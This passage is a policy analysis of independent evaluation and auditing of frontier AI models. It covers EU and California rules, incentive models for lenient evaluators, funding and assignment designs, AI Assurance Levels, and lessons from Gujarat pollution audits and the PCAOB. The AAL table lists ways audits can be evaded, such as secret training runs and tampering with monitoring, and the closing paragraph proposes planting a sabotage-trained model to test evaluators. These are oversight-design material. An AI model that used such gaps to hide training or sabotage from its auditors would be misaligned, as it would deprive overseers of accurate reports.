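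Brundage and colleagues warn, however, that the small number of qualified assessors may limit how far the code's requirement takes effect. If ten developers each released six models a year that needed outside evaluation for all four risks, they would need 240 evaluations. If each evaluation took five people 20 business days, the total would be 24,000 person-days, or roughly a year's full-time work for 110 people. That is about three times METR's staff, and some of the work requires specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. An industry of this size could easily exist in a few years, but that would be too late for a developer launching a model next month.

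The code is a compromise between these positions. It makes outside evaluation the default but excuses developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one. Soder and Oueslati had suggested a four-week search, the same length as the code's 20 business days. They did not propose the code's other exemption, for models similar to earlier ones.

The failed-search exemption could weaken the incentive the mandate is meant to create. If Alder does not want an outside evaluator, it can offer low pay and strict confidentiality terms, then report that nobody suitable applied. The AI Office can challenge the report, but it needs to know the market well enough to recognise a half-hearted search. Tougher qualification rules could make this worse. If the office's scoring system disqualifies half the existing evaluators, more searches will fail, and some models will be released with no outside evaluation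 when they could have had an imperfect one. It would be safer to start with moderate requirements and raise them as the field grows.

There is little evidence yet on whether the mandate is increasing the supply of outside evaluation. Evaluation has attracted funding in 2026, but much of it followed the companies' own pledges and pressure from the US government, so it is hard to attribute the funding to the EU. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still described independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

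#### How often developers use the exemptions

Nobody has published a count of how often developers use the exemptions. A developer without an outside evaluator must explain in its report to the AI Office which exemption it relied on, but does not have to publish the explanation.

The closest public evidence concerns outside testing in general. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the code's requirements. Several of the models it covers, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, came out before the code, so their developers had no exemption to claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy only 10% for having third parties replicate its evaluations, because the company said only that it "may" use additional outside evaluators, which is compatible with frequent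 outside testing or with none.

The AI Office could publish yearly totals for each exemption without revealing company secrets. Many exemptions for developers who could not find an evaluator would suggest that evaluators are too scarce or that developers offer them poor terms. If most exemptions were for models similar to earlier ones, the shortage of evaluators would matter less than critics of the mandate feared.

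## Proposals for a body that pays, assigns and inspects evaluators

The EU code requires many developers to look for an outside evaluator, but lets them choose and pay that evaluator themselves. California's SB 813 also lets the client choose and pay its evaluator, although a state agency will approve the evaluators. Several groups want to put an independent body between the company and its evaluator. Depending on the proposal, this body would collect the money, decide who evaluates whom, inspect the evaluators' work, or do all three.

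### What an evaluator gains by being lenient

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious fault in a client's model and cares only about money. Toning down the report pays if

chance of losing the client × business at stake > chance of exposure × penalty

The left side is the cost of honesty, so it counts only how much a frank report raises the chance of losing the client. Suppose Beacon, an invented evaluator, hopes for another $2 million of work from Alder, and a frank report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs Beacon $1 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost Beacon $5 million in fines and lost business, leniency costs an average of only $250,000. Beacon is therefore $750,000 better off on average if it is lenient.

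Beacon risks less by reporting honestly if a body assigns evaluators, because Alder can no longer hire someone else. Alder might still lobby against Beacon, so suppose the chance of losing the work falls to 5% rather than to zero. Inspection also makes leniency riskier. If inspectors recheck one report in five and recognise half of the lenient ones they recheck, the total chance that a lenient report is exposed rises to about 14.5%.

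| Arrangement | Cost of honesty | Cost of leniency | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | Leniency |
| Developer chooses, with inspection | $1,000,000 | $725,000 | Leniency |
| Neutral assignment | $100,000 | $250,000 | Honesty |
| Neutral assignment, with inspection | $100,000 | $725,000 | Honesty |

With these numbers, assignment discourages leniency more than inspection does. But a small firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If Beacon is worth only $1 million and would close after a scandal, leniency has an expected cost of $50,000 without inspection, so it is profitable even under neutral assignment. Inspection raises that expected cost to $145,000, which makes honesty the better choice again.

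Many evaluators would report a serious fault whatever the consequences for themselves, but they may then lose work to competitors who would not. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. His point is fair, although he sells audits himself.

A developer can withdraw access as well as money. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic but still depends on the company for access. A fund that pays evaluators would not end this dependence unless companies also had to give access to any evaluator the fund sent.

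### Four designs

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, would give the most power to a single body. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund them through an industry fee, assign them to audits and help new firms enter the market. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as independent technical experts, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead. But the clearinghouse could face the same political pressure. The fee is also opt-in, so a company that fears a bad audit can stay out unless its customers or the law give it a reason to join.

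Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in the Tech Policy Press article *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund that the industry would start itself. Their model is TÜV, the German safety inspection system, which began when more than 20 businessmen founded an inspection association after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. Each AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, would provide the first money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to another company after a set period.

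Kalkar and colleagues, whose rules for approving and inspecting evaluators came up in connection with SB 813, would make the fee compulsory. A fund administrator, governed separately from the approving body, would collect it and assign the work:

1. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
2. An independent committee rejects bids that lack the necessary skills, methods or security, and only then compares prices.
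3. If several bids are good enough, the committee rotates the work or selects competitively under published rules.
4. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick the replacement.
5. The administrator pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and delivery of the final assessment.

The administrator would not see the findings, since they might influence whom it hired next. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

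Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several existing arrangements. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that finance the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. In Britain, the financial regulator can appoint an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. They cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, as a weaker arrangement. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, but the board still depends on the company to add money to the trust.

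Brundage and colleagues focus on inspection. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, examine their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. A government would have final approval of the standards. Brundage also founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits and has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

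In this design, companies would at first continue to choose and pay their auditors, under standard contract terms. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of this arrangement and wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, they would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, require waiting periods between jobs in auditing and industry, and limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, because even an evaluator with six equally large clients gets about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

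| Power | Clearinghouse | Separate fund administrator | Industry's pooled fund | Auditor of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving evaluators | Clearinghouse | Approving body | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later | Auditor of auditors |
| Collecting the money | Clearinghouse, through an opt-in fee | Administrator, through a compulsory fee | The fund, from voluntary contributions | Nobody; companies mostly pay auditors directly |
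| Assigning evaluators | Clearinghouse | Administrator's committee | The fund | Companies, under standard terms |
| Inspecting their work | Clearinghouse, with government oversight | Approving body | No named inspector | Auditor of auditors |

By the model's criteria, the pooled fund reduces what evaluators lose by reporting honestly but does little to expose lenient reports. The auditor of auditors helps expose lenient reports but does little to reduce that loss. In theory, the clearinghouse and the separate administrator do both.

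### AI Assurance Levels

Work of very different depth can be called an audit, so an inspector needs to know what each audit was supposed to establish. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), though their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of tests, and the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
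| AAL-2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, with checks that the tested system is the one in use | Negligence; favourable results that the company has picked out | Secret training; sophisticated fraud; faults in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Access to everything, over several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year |
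| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, and several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Alder passes an audit of its public model but is secretly training a more dangerous one. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits would probably miss it. An AAL-3 auditor would compare the capacity of Alder's computers with records of how the company used them. If the computers could supply 100 million chip-hours in a year and the records account for only 80 million, the auditor would ask about the other 20 million.

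Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. The independence rules become stricter with each level, and from AAL-3 upwards someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

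The levels are useful because they show what an auditor has taken on trust. They don't measure the quality of the tests, so an AAL-2 audit based on a poor hacking test could be less informative than an AAL-1 audit based on a good one. AAL-2 audits should be affordable, since a contribution of $10 million, the low end of what Koivula and Tlaie propose, would pay for up to ten at $1 million each. Finding qualified people and giving them secure access is harder.

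### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence for neutral assignment comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. State rules required each plant to hire a private auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

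The auditors were regulated. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified teams every two years, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

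In 2009 and 2010 the researchers kept about half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

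Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer. This suggests that incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused most of the problem.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), shows the pattern of false readings. For suspended particles in the air, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same kind of plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had already cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce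 accurate reports at a profit.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the data suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, and the changes probably reinforce each other. For example, a plant can still bribe an auditor assigned by someone else, but the bribe has to be larger if a college may repeat the reading the next week.

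In a second experiment at the same time, more information about plants had little effect on pollution when it rarely led to serious consequences. The regulator roughly doubled its own inspections of some plants, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. It cited those plants for more than twice as many violations but imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties. In the preliminary results, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

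#### How far this applies to AI

The general lesson should carry over, because an AI evaluator that depends on its client has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Gujarat already had auditor qualifications, recertification and rotation, which many AI proposals recommend, but false reporting was still widespread.

The effect may differ in size for AI evaluation because some of the work is harder to check. A college could measure the same factory chimney with the same technique about ten days after the auditor. An inspector can repeat an AI benchmark in much the same way, but two competent red teams may find different weaknesses in the same model. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to pay evaluators for accuracy, and an inspector may not be able to tell a lenient report from a reasonable disagreement.

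Random assignment also works less well in a small market. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms took part. If Alder releases six models a year and a fund draws from five qualified evaluators, each evaluator would be assigned to Alder about once a year on average. Alder and the evaluators will get to know each other, and Alder could still make the work easier for those it likes.

There may also be less misconduct to remove among AI evaluators, since there is no sign that well-known ones invent results. Duflo and colleagues made a similar guess about Gujarat's largest plants, where most auditors were non-profit institutions with reputations to protect, but they had no data on those audits.

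### Credit ratings and company accounts

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess packages of mortgages. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings until house prices fell and many top-rated packages lost their value. The US government had approved the agencies, but this did not prevent the problem and may have made it worse by giving investors more reason to trust the ratings.

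The evidence that payment influenced the ratings is fairly good, though less direct than a randomised trial. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In another study, the team that monitored ratings inside one agency was more accurate than the team closer to its customers.

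In some ways AI evaluation resembles credit rating more than pollution measurement. In AI evaluation and credit rating, a few evaluators deal repeatedly with a few powerful clients and judge the likelihood of events that may not happen for years. But paying rating agencies through a neutral body would have solved only part of their problem. A rating also depended on a statistical model of the mortgage market, and an agency with no stake in the result could still have used a bad model.

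#### The PCAOB

AI proposals most often copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after false accounting brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* describes how auditors' self-regulation had failed to prevent the fraud. Koivula and Tlaie point out that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions as the company's consultant.

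The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors, investigates them and can fine them. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits at least 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Fees on public companies and brokers fund this work. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB makes misconduct more likely to be exposed, but an auditor can still lose a client by reporting honestly. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

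It is hard to tell from the board's results whether inspection has improved audits. In one year, inspectors examined audits by more than 200 firms and found deficiencies in 46% of them, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Whitehouse. This could mean audits are still poor after two decades of inspection, or that inspectors are good at finding faults. The board also tends to pick audits that look risky, so the figure overstates how common deficiencies are among all audits.

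A sudden improvement in inspection results is also hard to interpret. In August 2026 the board published much better results for the four largest audit firms, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of listed companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the improvement astonishing and asks whether the audits got better or the inspections got easier. It gives reason to suspect that the board is under pressure to overlook problems at these firms.

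This problem would be harder for an auditor of AI auditors, because AI auditing lacks the detailed rules that accountants share. Accounting rules cover how to record a sale or value a factory, so a second accountant can often say that the first was wrong. A useful inspector of AI auditors would need a measure that its own strictness does not affect. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

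NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes the accounting model as relatively effective and lists boards like the PCAOB among ideas that could apply to AI. Under this model, private bodies write the standards and a regulator supervises them, which could suit AI because most of the expertise is outside government.

### Britain's decision to build a profession first

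Keir Starmer's government, which ended in 2026, considered accrediting evaluators in Britain but decided that it was too early. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the government's plans in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). "Assurance" here covers all kinds of checks on AI systems, mostly on ordinary business products. The government counted 524 companies in the British assurance market and estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but firms that do third-party work are a small part of it.

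The roadmap weighed three ways of showing customers that an evaluator is good:

| Scheme | What it would certify | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual people's skills and conduct | Prepare for it now |
| Process certification | The procedure an evaluator follows | Not yet |
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality | Not yet |

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would have accredited the organisations. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the main drawback is that accreditation depends on global technical standards, few of which exist so far. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that the government thought the market too young for general requirements that would fit every organisation in it.

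Instead, the government chose to develop the profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) explains that this usually involves training or certification, and can include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. The government also promised a skills framework and a fund for new assurance methods.

Progress since then has mostly been in setting up the organisations that will do the work. BCS, the professional body for computing, now chairs a consortium. It plans to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information evaluators need from companies, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. By June 2026 the trade association techUK was leading an industry advisory group, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute worked on measurement (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap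 Takes its Next Step*). The consortium still has to recommend whether professionals should be certified or only registered.

UKAS has meanwhile been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and presents this as support for the roadmap. The certificate covers how a company organises its work on AI, not whether a particular model is dangerous.

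The British approach avoids certifying organisations against requirements that nobody knows how to write. But it does not change who chooses or pays the evaluator, so Beacon's calculations would be much the same. Qualifications did not solve this problem in Gujarat, where the auditors had the right degrees. Who chooses and pays the evaluator matters much more when a developer needs a favourable report to show to other people than when a hospital wants to know whether a product works.

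### Objections to a powerful central body

#### Capture

A single body has the same weakness as the consortium proposed in 2023, because whoever controls it can influence the whole field. Neutral assignment also makes evaluators dependent on the assigner, so instead of pleasing Alder, Beacon has to please the officials who decide whether it gets any work.

Those officials may have the same problem Beacon had if contributions are voluntary. Suppose Alder provides $30 million of a fund's $100 million a year and threatens to leave after a harsh report. The fund then has a strong reason to send Alder a gentler evaluator next time. A compulsory fee removes this threat, which is a good reason to prefer Kalkar and colleagues' plan to the two opt-in schemes.

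Political pressure is harder to remove, and a board can come under attack both for doing too little and for existing. The PCAOB's members lost their posts in 2021, after Senators Sanders and Warren complained that the board had sharply reduced enforcement and weakened the rules on auditors' independence. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the board's acting chair was publicly defending the value of its work.

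Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of an AI board, and would give many seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. This makes capture by one government less likely, but governments that disagree about AI could stop the board from acting. Kalkar and colleagues divide the powers, although their fund administrator would be part of the approving body. Choosing at random from the evaluators qualified for a given type of work, as the Gujarat researchers did, would be a simple additional safeguard, because officials could not reward a friendly evaluator by selecting it.

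#### Slow standards

A central body could take years to revise rules for models that change every few months. Brundage and colleagues favour fixed goals and flexible methods, an approach that would also suit benchmarks. A lasting rule might require auditors to test a model with its safeguards removed, while the specific hacking tests could change whenever they became too easy. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance because the company has changed the model.

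#### The cost to small evaluators

Accreditation has fixed costs. If the paperwork and inspections cost $200,000 a year, a firm with $1 million in revenue spends a fifth of it on them, while a consulting firm with $1 billion spends 0.02%. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit argued in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that requirements set too high could also keep out the new firms most likely to bring better methods.

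Both of the more detailed plans try to deal with this. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for new evaluators, training and shared methods. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor, and would train university researchers to take part. They would also protect auditors from some lawsuits, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models. Only auditors who followed good practice would be protected, and victims would still have someone to sue.

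These measures would cost the fund money, but having only a few large evaluators would be worse, because neutral assignment achieves little when there are so few to choose from.

#### Accreditation before the methods work

This is the most serious objection, because official approval could lend authority to tests that do not measure the danger. Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing in the requirement for proven methods and having evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question.

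A neutral fund could start paying and assigning evaluators before evaluation methods are proven, and publish their reports without certifying anyone. Evaluators would lose their reason to please the developers they assess, and readers would have no official label to misinterpret. Inspectors could begin with simple checks, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported and disclosed its conflicts of interest.

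AI may allow a kind of check that was impractical in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. The equivalent for pollution would be to encourage some factories to pollute more. For AI, an inspector could retrain an open-weight model to sabotage certain programming tasks, then send it to several evaluators as an ordinary assignment. Kalkar and colleagues recommend mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work where possible. If only one evaluator missed the planted fault, the inspector would have good reason to examine that evaluator more closely. If they all missed it, the problem would more likely be the method. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, though, so failing such a test would be more informative than passing it.
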